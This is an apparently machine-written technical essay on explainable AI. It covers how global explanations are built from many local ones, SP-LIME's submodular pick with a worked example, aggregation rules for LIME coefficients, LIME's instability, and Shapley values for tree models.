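# Building global explanations of a model from many local explanations

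## Local and global explanations, and the general way from one to the other

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to give people usable accounts of how such models reach their outputs. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave its output for one input, or for inputs very near it, such as why one applicant got a low score. A global explanation is an account of how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs, such as how it generally uses income, debts and age. Many methods build a global explanation by producing many local ones and combining them into what is called a composite explanation.

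People formulate the prediction task and collect examples with known answers, but a learning algorithm finds the model's decision rule by searching for the one that performs best (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021, *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*). When the inputs have many features, the rule tends to contain many interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. A neural network stores its rule in a very large set of numerical weights, and a person can print out every one of them and still be unable to state how the network uses a feature such as income. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary, so a published model can still be a black box.

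A local explanation answers a question such as "Why was this example classified as a car?" (Schwalbe and Finzel, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), while a global explanation concerns the logic of the whole model. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that can serve for both. It starts from a model f, a class of simple candidate models, a measure of error and a measure of complexity. A candidate explains f on a region of inputs if its complexity stays under a set limit and its error on that region is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate in the class can reach. The explanation is local if the region is a ball of radius r around one input, and global if the region includes all the inputs on which people intend to use the model.

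A model is easier to explain over a small region than over all its inputs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that an explanation covering fewer inputs can achieve a better combination of simplicity and agreement with the model. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe in *ExplainReduce* that describing a complex function everywhere may require the function itself, which defeats the purpose of explaining it. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) treats combining local explainers as a third option, which should keep some of the detail that a single global explainer removes.

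### Three formats

Imagine a bank whose model gives one applicant a repayment probability of 0.80, against 0.60 for the average applicant.

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Here the numbers might be +0.25 for income, −0.06 for debts and +0.01 for age, which add up to the difference of 0.20. Such numbers are often based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. For an image, the features are pixels and the attribution is a heatmap.

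A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the explained model, either on one region of inputs or on all of them. For this applicant, it might be a linear formula in which each extra thousand of income adds 0.01 to the probability and each extra debt subtracts 0.03. A surrogate makes predictions, so anyone can check it by changing the income slightly and comparing its prediction with the new output of the bank's model. The LIME method fits such surrogates to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

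A rule pairs a condition with an output, such as "if income is at least 38,000, approve." *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) has a similar loan example, in which income alone makes the decision very likely, whatever the applicant's age.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation at an input x as a region around x together with a simple function that should match the model inside that region. Rules and local surrogates both fit this definition. For a rule, the region is a box and the function is a constant. For an explanation that uses the model's gradient (its rate of change at x), the region is a small ball and the function is linear. Shapley values do not fit, because it is unclear what region they describe or what local function they stand for, so we cannot tell from them how far from the applicant the explanation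 still holds.

### The construction in steps

Methods that go from local to global differ a great deal in detail, but the same six steps describe most of them.

1. Sample inputs from the population that the composite should describe.
2. Run the local method on each sampled input.
3. Put the explanations in a common format, so that one can compare them.
4. Combine them. The operation used here is the combining rule, and it may select a few explanations, average them, group similar ones or merge them.
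5. State which part of the composite applies to which input. This is the assignment rule.
6. Test the composite against the model, preferably on inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

Local error is any error in the separate explanations after step 2. Sampling, combining and assigning can add further error, which we call combining error.

Step 2 can take a lot of computation. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) deals with text classifiers. Its running example reduces the local explanations of a spam detector to the ten terms that matter most across a collection of documents. In principle, this requires a heavy computation for every token (roughly, every word) of every document, using methods designed to explain a single decision.

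Step 3 is routine for a table of loan applicants, since every applicant has an income. It is harder for photographs, because a local explanation of an image classifier marks patches of one picture, and the same position in another picture may show only sky. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) solves this by translating patches into named parts of the object. The pipeline divides each image into segments, finds a visually similar image in a gallery with annotated parts, and matches the parts of one to the parts of the other. It then searches for local explanations of each image, states them in terms of parts, and greedily assembles a short global explanation that covers the model's predictions on the dataset.

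For step 6, Seppäläinen and colleagues measure input coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one explanation in the composite predicts the model's output with a loss of at most ε. Finding the best explanation for an input requires knowing the model's output. Someone with a new input has to rely on the assignment rule, which may pick a worse explanation. Input coverage is therefore an upper limit on how often the composite is accurate enough in use.

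### Why any local method will do

These steps don't depend on how the local method works or what format its explanations take. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explainer as a map that returns an explanation for every model and every input. We can run any such explainer on n sampled inputs and list each input with its explanation. With a rule that looks up the i-th entry for the i-th input, this list is already a global description of the sampled inputs. It loses no information, because it returns exactly what the local method returned for each input. Every other composite replaces this list with something shorter.

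The argument is nearly trivial and achieves little. Under Fossemò and colleagues' definition, the list would usually not count as an explanation, because its complexity grows with n and soon exceeds any sensible limit. One explanation per data point easily makes hundreds or thousands, which Seppäläinen and colleagues expect to overwhelm users. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. The list can be shortened because many local explanations are redundant. In earlier work with SLISEMAP, which places data points near each other when their local explanations are similar, members of the Helsinki group found that most points could be explained almost as well by a neighbour's local model as by their own.

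The list also has no entry for an input outside the sample. One can guess an explanation for a new input, for instance by reusing that of the most similar sampled input. Seppäläinen and colleagues do this, using straight-line distance to measure similarity. It worked reasonably well in their experiments, though they concede that it has obvious limitations and advise users to pick a distance that suits their data. An explanation that comes with a region already covers every input inside it. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that these regions often shrink exponentially as the number of features grows, so in high dimensions a sample of realistic size leaves most of the space uncovered. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* warns that an explanation fitted to a sparse sample can also miss interactions that become visible only after observing a substantial part of the input space.

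A list of local explanations is only as accurate as the explanations in it. When the model and the local function are both binary classifiers, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure an explanation's error as the share of inputs in its region on which the two classifiers disagree. To score a whole set of explanations, they count how many have an error of at least some threshold γ. They prefer this to averaging the errors, because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones. But a set of explanations can score perfectly and still explain nothing. If each region contains only a single point, a constant function always matches the model there, and the list is just a table of inputs and outputs.

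### A model with a switch

A toy model shows why the choice of combining rule matters. The model has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, and ignores x2. It outputs x1 when the switch x3 is on and −x1 when the switch is off. The local explanation is the slope in x1, meaning how much the output changes when x1 goes up by one. The switch is on for 70% of inputs, so the slope is +1 for those inputs and −1 for the other 30%, and every one of these local explanations is correct.

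The obvious way to combine the slopes is to average them, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, but no input has a slope of 0.4. Averaging their sizes and ignoring their signs gives 1. This is the right strength for every input, but it loses the direction, and a model that always output x1 would get the same score. Grouping the inputs by whether their slope is +1 or −1, and adding that the switch decides which group an input belongs to, gives an exact description.

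If x1 averages zero and varies independently of the switch, then 0.4 times x1 is the best straight-line approximation of the model by squared error, but it still misses 84% of the variance in the output. If the class of candidates contains only straight lines, this approximation qualifies as a global explanation under the definition of Fossemò and colleagues, which requires only that the error be close to the lowest in the class, however large that is. The figure of 0.4 depends on how often the switch is on. If the switch were on for half the inputs, the average slope would be zero and x1 would seem not to matter, even though the model would be the same.

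None of the local explanations contains the switch, because each gives only a slope in x1, which is a single number. Finding the switch requires comparing the inputs in the two groups to see what distinguishes them, and it enters the composite through the assignment rule at step 5. Without that rule, the formulas "x1" and "minus x1" would still have an input coverage of 100%, but a person with a new input would not know which to use. The composite can match the model exactly because the model is a toy. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model completely would equal the model, so the model would have been interpretable in the first place, as this one is.

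*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) gives a version of this example. It uses 1,000 generated data points in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of one feature when a third feature is negative, and rises by 5 when it is not. For a boosted-tree model fitted to these data, the partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one feature varies, was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect. But the curves for individual data points formed two groups, one rising and one falling. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses slopes of +3 and −3 and a small neural network. Its algorithm searches for where the slope changes by trying every split on every candidate feature and keeping the one that leaves the local curves on each side most alike. A single split, at about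 zero on the third feature, removed almost all of the disagreement among the local curves. The same thing happens in real data. In a bike-rental dataset, the effect of the hour of the day differs between working days and days off, but the average curve doesn't show this.

*Effector* (2024), a software package for drawing such curves, calls this problem by its established name, aggregation bias, and notes that one curve per region still covers the whole input space, but in finer detail. Plain averaging remains common. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, lists as an advantage of most local approaches that their explanations can be averaged to show general behaviour. This is reasonable when features do not interact.

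### Modes

The two groups in the toy example are modes. A mode is a group of inputs that the model handles in the same way, as judged by the chosen kind of local explanation. A different kind of local explanation can give different modes for the same model.

The number of modes a model has depends on the format of the explanations. The switch model has two modes if each explanation records the slope in x1, but only one if it records just the size of that slope. Some attribution methods multiply the slope by the value of the feature. An input with x1 = 2 and the switch on then scores +2, and so does an input with x1 = −2 and the switch off. Grouping by these scores puts the two inputs together, although raising x1 would push their outputs in opposite directions. Rules for the sign of the output give four groups, one for each combination of the switch and the sign of x1. Each of these groupings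 is accurate for its own format. Herbinger and colleagues note a related effect in an earlier method of theirs, which looks for regions suited to one feature at a time. The regions typically differ from one feature to another.

Several methods aim at modes directly. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, and Global Attribution Mapping, which forms subpopulations of inputs with similar attributions. Researchers can test whether a method recovers modes by building known ones into the data. Seppäläinen and colleagues generated four clusters of inputs, gave each its own random linear formula plus noise, and reduced the resulting local explanations to a small set. Most held-out inputs were assigned to the right explanation, and the coefficients of the chosen explanations corresponded well to those of the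 original formulas. The test was favourable because both the explanations and the original formulas were linear.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

A composite can pass step 6 and still be wrong about the model, because fidelity and faithfulness are different properties. Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs, and faithfulness is how well an explanation reports what the model relies on. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that papers use both words for how well an explanation captures a model's true behaviour. For explanations that can simulate the model, they often define faithfulness as accuracy of approximation, which is fidelity as defined here.

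Fidelity is easy to compute, but it depends on the distribution of inputs over which it is measured. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines the loss of a surrogate g as the average of (g(X) − f(X))², with X drawn from a stated distribution of inputs, and stresses that this need not be the distribution used to fit g. In the switch model, the surrogate "output x1" has zero loss on inputs with the switch on. Over the whole population, its loss is 1.2 times the average of x1 squared, which is higher than the loss of a surrogate that always outputs zero.

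Suppose we add a lamp to the switch model, wired to be lit exactly when the switch is on, and record its state as x4. The description "x1 when the lamp is lit, minus x1 when it is dark" reproduces every output in the population, so it has perfect fidelity even though the model never uses x4. The error would show only on an input where the lamp and the switch disagree, such as one with the lamp lit and the switch off.

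In real data, correlated features play the lamp's role. Rudin describes models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because race is correlated with both in the available datasets, a fairly accurate imitation could use race and make the original model appear to use it too. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. They also built an example of the reverse case, a bail classifier that used race and gender with an explanation that omitted both and cited features such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw that explanation than when they saw the classifier's own rules.

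Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires a further premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The lamp is a counterexample. Measurements on language models suggest how far the assumption can be off in practice. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It measured the models' confidence in the answer and how much deleting a single sentence of the prompt changed that confidence. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 for confidence in the answer and 0.451 for the effects of deletion. The gap narrows after accounting for the correct answer and reverses on questions that both models get right, so part of the higher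 figure reflects agreement on whether the answer to easy questions is yes or no. These models were also not built to imitate one another, so the result bears on surrogates only by analogy.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires an intervention, for example erasing the features it ranks highest to see whether the output changes, or erasing the lowest-ranked ones to see whether the output stays the same. In the terms of *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, such tests look for false negatives (important features that the explanation missed), false positives, or both. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will always pass, since an explanation is an approximation and by definition loses information. They propose grading faithfulness by degree, separately for different models and tasks or for different parts of the input space. Grading by parts of the input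 space suits a composite divided into modes, since each mode can have its own score.

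## Showing users a few chosen explanations: SP-LIME

The simplest way to shorten a list of local explanations is to keep only a few. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and a rule for choosing which of its explanations to show. They called the rule submodular pick and the combination SP-LIME. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model may have the patience to read only ten explanations, and ten chosen at random could easily repeat each other.

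### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME describes an input by parts that a person can recognise, whatever features the model itself uses. For a text the parts are words, and for an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. To explain the output of a model f for an input x, LIME makes N altered copies of x by deleting random words or greying out random superpixels. The number of deletions also varies at random, so some copies are nearly complete and others nearly empty. LIME runs f on each copy z and gives the copy a weight

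π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance (cosine distance for text, for example) and σ sets how fast the weight falls as copies get further from the original. It then looks for a linear function g that makes the following loss small:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the copies, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of x are still present in z. The function g has one coefficient per part, and at most K of them can be nonzero, because people can't make sense of hundreds of coefficients. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

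Suppose a spam filter gives an email a spam probability of 0.9, and nearby copies without the word "winner" score about 0.4 lower than similar copies with it. Then "winner" gets a coefficient of about 0.4. This coefficient describes the effect of deleting the word from this email, and the effect could be quite different in another email.

Ribeiro and colleagues' main example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism." It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. To check LIME against a known answer, Ribeiro and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.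 Such sparse models suit a method that lists ten words, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge harder cases. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro," no list of superpixels can explain why, and if a model is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no good linear g.

### The submodular pick

The pick starts from a table W with one row for each explained input and one column for each word. The entry W_ij is the size of word j's coefficient in explanation i, ignoring its sign, or zero if the word is not in that explanation. The global importance of word j is

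I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

so a word gains importance by appearing in many explanations or by having large coefficients. The square root dampens the effect. A word with the same coefficient in 100 explanations is worth ten times as much as a word that has it in one.

The feature coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them:

c(V) = Σ_j I_j · [1 if W_ij > 0 for some i in V, otherwise 0]

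Coverage counts each word once, no matter how many explanations in V contain it, which discourages repetition. The budget B is the number of explanations the user is willing to read, and SP-LIME aims to find the B explanations that together have the highest coverage. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. SP-LIME instead uses a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage the most until it has B explanations.

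The greedy choice always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. At any round, adding all B explanations from the best set to those already chosen would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible. Shared words count only once, so the gains from adding each of the B separately must sum to at least that gap, and at least one of them must close 1/B of it or more. The greedy step does at least as well as that one. Each round therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/B of the gap. After B rounds, the remaining gap is at most a fraction (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, and that fraction is always less than 1/e. The argument relies on submodularity, which means that an explanation adds less the more the user has already seen, and which gives the submodular pick its name. Seppäläinen and colleagues give the exact bound for a given budget, which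 is 75% for two explanations and 65% for ten.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the explanations of five newsgroup posts mention five different words in total. Every coefficient is 1 or 0, and the user will read two of the explanations.

| | church | posting | faith | host | moral | Gain, round 1 | Gain, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.41 | 1.41 |
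| Post 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.15 | (chosen) |
| Post 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.73 | 0 |
| Post 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.83 | 1.41 |
| Post 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | | |
| I_j | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.00 | | |

In round 1, post 2 adds the most coverage, 2.00 + 1.41 + 1.73 = 5.15. In round 2, post 3 would add nothing because the user has already seen both of its words. Posts 1 and 4 would each add "church," worth 1.41, and post 5 would add "moral," worth 1.00. SP-LIME therefore picks post 1 or post 4 and finishes with a coverage of 6.56.

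The best pair is posts 4 and 5, which contain all five words and have a coverage of 7.56. The greedy algorithm misses this pair because it starts with post 2, which has the highest coverage of any single post. Its pair still reaches 87% of the maximum, above the guaranteed 75%. But random pairs of these five posts average 5.94, or 79% of the maximum, which is also above 75%. The guarantee rules out a very bad choice, and only experiments can show whether the greedy choice beats a random one by enough to matter.

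Coverage also ignores some information a user might want. W drops the signs, so a word that counts towards Atheism in one post and against it in another looks the same in both. In the switch model, once the user has seen a slope of +1, a slope of −1 adds nothing to coverage, so SP-LIME may show only one of the two modes. SP-LIME also has no rule for assigning new inputs to explanations, so the user has to judge which of the B explained examples, if any, a new input resembles.

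### Tests with simulated and human users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the pick on simulated users. They added ten artificial words to product reviews so that, in the training and validation data, each word appeared in 20% of reviews in one class and 10% in the other. In the test data, each word was equally common in both classes. They then trained pairs of random forests (classifiers made of many decision trees) until they found a pair whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user looked at B explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial word that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted words. Over 800 runs, LIME with the pick found the better forest more often than any other combination of explainer and selection rule. Its lead over LIME with random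 selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. This setting favours the pick because the simulated user recognises every artificial word on sight, and so benefits most from seeing many different influential words, which the pick maximises.

In the next experiment, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier. One was trained on the original posts and the other after the removal of many words that would not generalise. The first version scored 94.0% on the original test data and the cleaned one 88.6%, but on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects the first scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%. Anyone relying on test accuracy would therefore have picked the worse classifier. Each participant saw six documents with up to six highlighted words from each classifier, and there were 100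 participants per setting. Most chose correctly in every setting, and they did much better when the pick selected the documents than when the documents were selected at random.

In another experiment, Mechanical Turk workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately without each person's marked words. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 final classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose with both methods, but more with the pick than with random selection. Each path through the three rounds took about 11 minutes of work and removed an average of 200 words with the pick and 157 with random selection. Part of the pick's advantage may be that people who see more different words delete more of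 them, but this is a fair advantage because the method is meant to show people more words.

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. All the students saw the same fixed set of ten images, which included one husky in snow and one wolf without it, so the result supports showing people local explanations but does not test the pick. The pick could not have selected these images, because superpixels from different photographs do not share columns in W, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues left to future work.

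A larger, pre-registered experiment found no benefit from SP-LIME's selection rule. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, wanted to teach people to recognise fake hotel reviews by showing them how a classifier does it. They divided 480 crowd workers among six conditions, including no training, ten random examples and ten examples chosen by SP-LIME's rule, and then had everyone label 20 new reviews without help. The researchers predicted that selected examples would work better than random ones, but people got about 60% right after any kind of training. Only random examples and a list of written guidelines led to significantly better results than no training. With 80 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

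Poor local explanations cannot account for this result, because the highlighted words came from the coefficients of the linear classifier itself, not from LIME. But the task was different. Mechanical Turk workers can tell that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion as soon as they see it, so each new word is useful to them. Lai and colleagues asked people to learn that "Chicago" suggests a fake review, and in preliminary interviews all 12 participants who had seen selected examples were confused about why the highlighted words mattered. Showing more words is of little help to people who can't make sense of them. The evidence for the pick is therefore strongest when users already know which features a model should not be using.

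### Is the importance score any good?

The 2016 experiments tested the pick only as a whole, without testing I_j on its own. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested it separately under the name GALE. They trained one neural network to classify sentences from reviews as positive or negative and another to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They then ran LIME on each network's test data and combined the coefficients in three ways.

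One rule was LIME's own importance score, I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij). Another divided the summed coefficients by the number of explanations in which the word has a non-zero coefficient:

I_j(average) = Σ_i W_ij / (number of i with W_ij > 0)

LIME's score and the average coefficient can rank words very differently. Suppose "the" has a coefficient of 0.01 in each of 400 sentences and "awful" has a coefficient of 0.5 in each of four. LIME's score is √4 = 2 for "the" and √2 ≈ 1.41 for "awful," while the averages are 0.01 and 0.5.

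The remaining rule, homogeneity-weighted importance, penalises words that matter for many classes at once. For each class c, it computes LIME's score using only the documents that the model put in c, and divides by the sum of these scores over all classes, which gives a share p_cj. The entropy H_j = −Σ_c p_cj log p_cj is low if one class has nearly all of the word's importance. The rule then scales LIME's score down as entropy rises:

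I_j(homogeneity) = (1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)) · I_j

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

To compare the rules, van der Linden and colleagues adapted a deletion test for local explanations into a global one. They ranked the words of each document by their global importance, deleted them one at a time from the top, and recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell. The score after up to K deletions is

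AOPC(K) = 1/(K + 1) · average over documents of Σ_k [f(x) − f(x without its top k words)]

with k running from 0 to K. A good ranking makes this curve rise steeply, since the most influential words go first.

LIME's importance score did only slightly better than deleting words at random. Its curve began no more steeply than the random one, so the words it ranked highest had no more effect than words chosen at random. Both alternatives did clearly better on both tasks. The average did slightly better on the two-class task, and the homogeneity-weighted score rose more steeply on the task with 20 topics, where a word may be decisive for one topic and irrelevant to the rest.

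Each rule received the same LIME coefficients, so the differences between the curves came from the combining rule. The problem is adding up the sizes of a word's coefficients over every occurrence, which lets common words such as "the" accumulate a high score from tiny coefficients, many of them probably just noise. Taking the square root of the sum has no effect on the order of the words. Adding coefficients from different documents also makes sense only if they are comparable, but van der Linden and colleagues point out that their size depends on how many words an explanation contains and on the output it has to reproduce.

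The damage to SP-LIME's choice of explanations may be smaller than the deletion test suggests. A word's importance counts only once per set, and most explanations would contain a common word, so it soon stops influencing the choice. The deletion test measures how well the score ranks words, not how much a better score would improve the selected explanations.

The ranking of the rules also depends on the test. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* applied the same three rules to a different local method, Anchor, which marks a word if the model would very probably keep its decision when other words changed but that word stayed. The average did worst, and the square root of the number of marks came close to the best. But this test deleted one fixed list of up to 20 words from the whole collection, so documents without those words did not change. Rare words therefore had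 little effect on the result, and the average favours rare words, such as "tipping" and "kumar" in product reviews. GALE's test deletes words from every document, so a rare word competes only with the other words in its document. A good score also did not guarantee a useful list. For one class of toy reviews, the top ten words by the square-root rule included "disappointment" and "broke," but also "the," "to" and "this."

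### LIME's instability

LIME draws new altered copies of the input each time it runs, so two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise, because distant copies get little weight. But in *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) later ran LIME 100 times on one patient in a breast-cancer dataset and found that only three features appeared consistently. The model was a random forest, and each run used 1,000 copies and gave five features as the explanation.

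They also measured the overlap between runs as the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Over 20 runs, the average overlap ranged from 0.59 to 1.0 for the random forest, depending on how many of the top features they compared. For a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs per patient, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. At the lower end of that range, two lists of five features typically share one or two.

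More copies help, but the number needed varies. On film reviews from the IMDB website, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that below about 4,000 copies, a slight change in their number led to quite different explanations, and that earlier analyses had used as few as 500. S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, sets the number automatically. Each time the lasso is about to add a feature, a statistical test estimates whether that feature would still beat the runner-up on a fresh set of copies. If it probably wouldn't, S-LIME generates more copies and starts again. This raised the overlap for the random forest to 1.0 for the top four features and 0.85 for all five. For the sepsis model, the overlap rose to between 0.78 and 1.0, with up to 100,000 copies per explanation, a hundred times as many as before. Generating that many copies for every row of W would take a lot of computation.

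LIME's heatmaps for images also often change with the random seed, according to *SAM* (2020). Fixing the seed makes the runs agree, but only by always returning the same one of several possible answers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) separates sampling noise from sensitivity to LIME's settings and from variation between the inputs explained, and treats the last as a reason to doubt LIME as a global explanation. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that instability is still the most frequent criticism of LIME and that runs can even contradict each other. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues list stability among five known weaknesses that variants of LIME try to repair, and note that a user who sees an explanation change cannot tell whether the method or the model is responsible. Switching to another attribution method may help, since *Statistical and Structural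 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) got more stable results with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, than with LIME in a test on synthetic data.

The pick's formulas make it sensitive to this kind of error. A word counts as covered if its coefficient is not zero, even if the lasso selected it by accident. Because an explanation can hold only K words, the accidental word may also take the place of one that matters. The greedy algorithm favors words the user has not yet seen, and accidental words are often new. Their importance is low, but the square root narrows the gap. A word with a single coefficient of 0.04 scores 0.2, while a word with that coefficient in 100 explanations scores only 2. The 2016 experiments with simulated users used 15,000 copies per explanation, so they probably had less noise than a typical run with a few thousand.

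### The pick against its rivals

SP-LIME should choose examples that differ from each other more than random ones do. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) measured this for small sets as the average distance from each chosen example to its nearest neighbour in the set. SP-LIME's examples were slightly farther apart than random ones in feature importances (0.63 against 0.60) and in the model's outputs (4.38 against 3.87), but closer together in the input features themselves (3.20 against 3.75). The paper's own method, which divides the inputs into regions and fits a linear model in each, chose examples that were farther apart on all three measures. This is one small comparison, from a paper that proposes a competing method.

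In the most direct recent comparison, also by the developers of a competing method, Seppäläinen and colleagues (2025) found that their ExplainReduce matched or beat SP-LIME's pick on fidelity and input coverage, and that both methods finished in seconds. Fidelity and coverage reward explanations that predict the model's outputs on many other inputs, whereas the pick selects explanations only for the features they mention.

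## Averaging Shapley values over a dataset

When SP-LIME ranks words badly, the cause may be LIME's noisy coefficients or the importance score that adds them up. For models built from decision trees, we can compute a different attribution, the Shapley value, exactly and without sampling noise, which makes it easier to tell which errors come from the definition of the local explanation and which come from averaging.

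### The Shapley value of a feature

Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in the early 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a model, we treat the features as the players, and the winnings are the gap between the output for one input and the average output. Suppose we know none of the input's features, so our best guess is the average output. We then reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the expected output. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

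φ_i(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when we know only the values of the features in S, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before i. People usually call the results SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations.

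*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small models that score a patient's risk based on whether they have a fever and a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Model A gives a score of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same but adds 10 points for a cough.

| What we know about the patient | Expected score, Model A | Expected score, Model B |
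|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Has a fever | 40 | 45 |
| Has a cough | 40 | 50 |
| Has both | 80 | 90 |

For a patient with both symptoms, whichever symptom we reveal first in Model A adds 20 points and the other adds 40, so each gets the average, 30. In Model B, the cough adds 25 points if it comes first and 45 if second, so its value is 35. The fever still adds 20 or 40 and gets 30. When 34 crowd workers saw Model A and divided the 60 points between the symptoms as they thought best, the most common answer was an equal split.

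The example also shows two general properties of Shapley values. Local accuracy means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output (30 + 30 = 80 − 20 in Model A, and 35 + 30 = 90 − 25 in Model B). Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are already known, that feature's value does not fall. The cough contributes 5 points more in Model B than in Model A in either order, and its value rises from 30 to 35.

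According to Lundberg and colleagues, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with these two properties and a minor third one, that missing features get no credit. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample. The proof also needs symmetry, which requires two features with identical contributions to get equal values. Lundberg and Lee had called this condition redundant in their original 2017 SHAP paper. With symmetry added, the result holds, but only for a fixed v. It doesn't determine which v to use, and much of the later dispute concerns that choice.

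### Exact values for tree models

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which computes Shapley values for single decision trees and for models that sum the outputs of many trees. To find v(S) for one tree, TreeExplainer starts at the top and follows the input's branch at each split on a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way.

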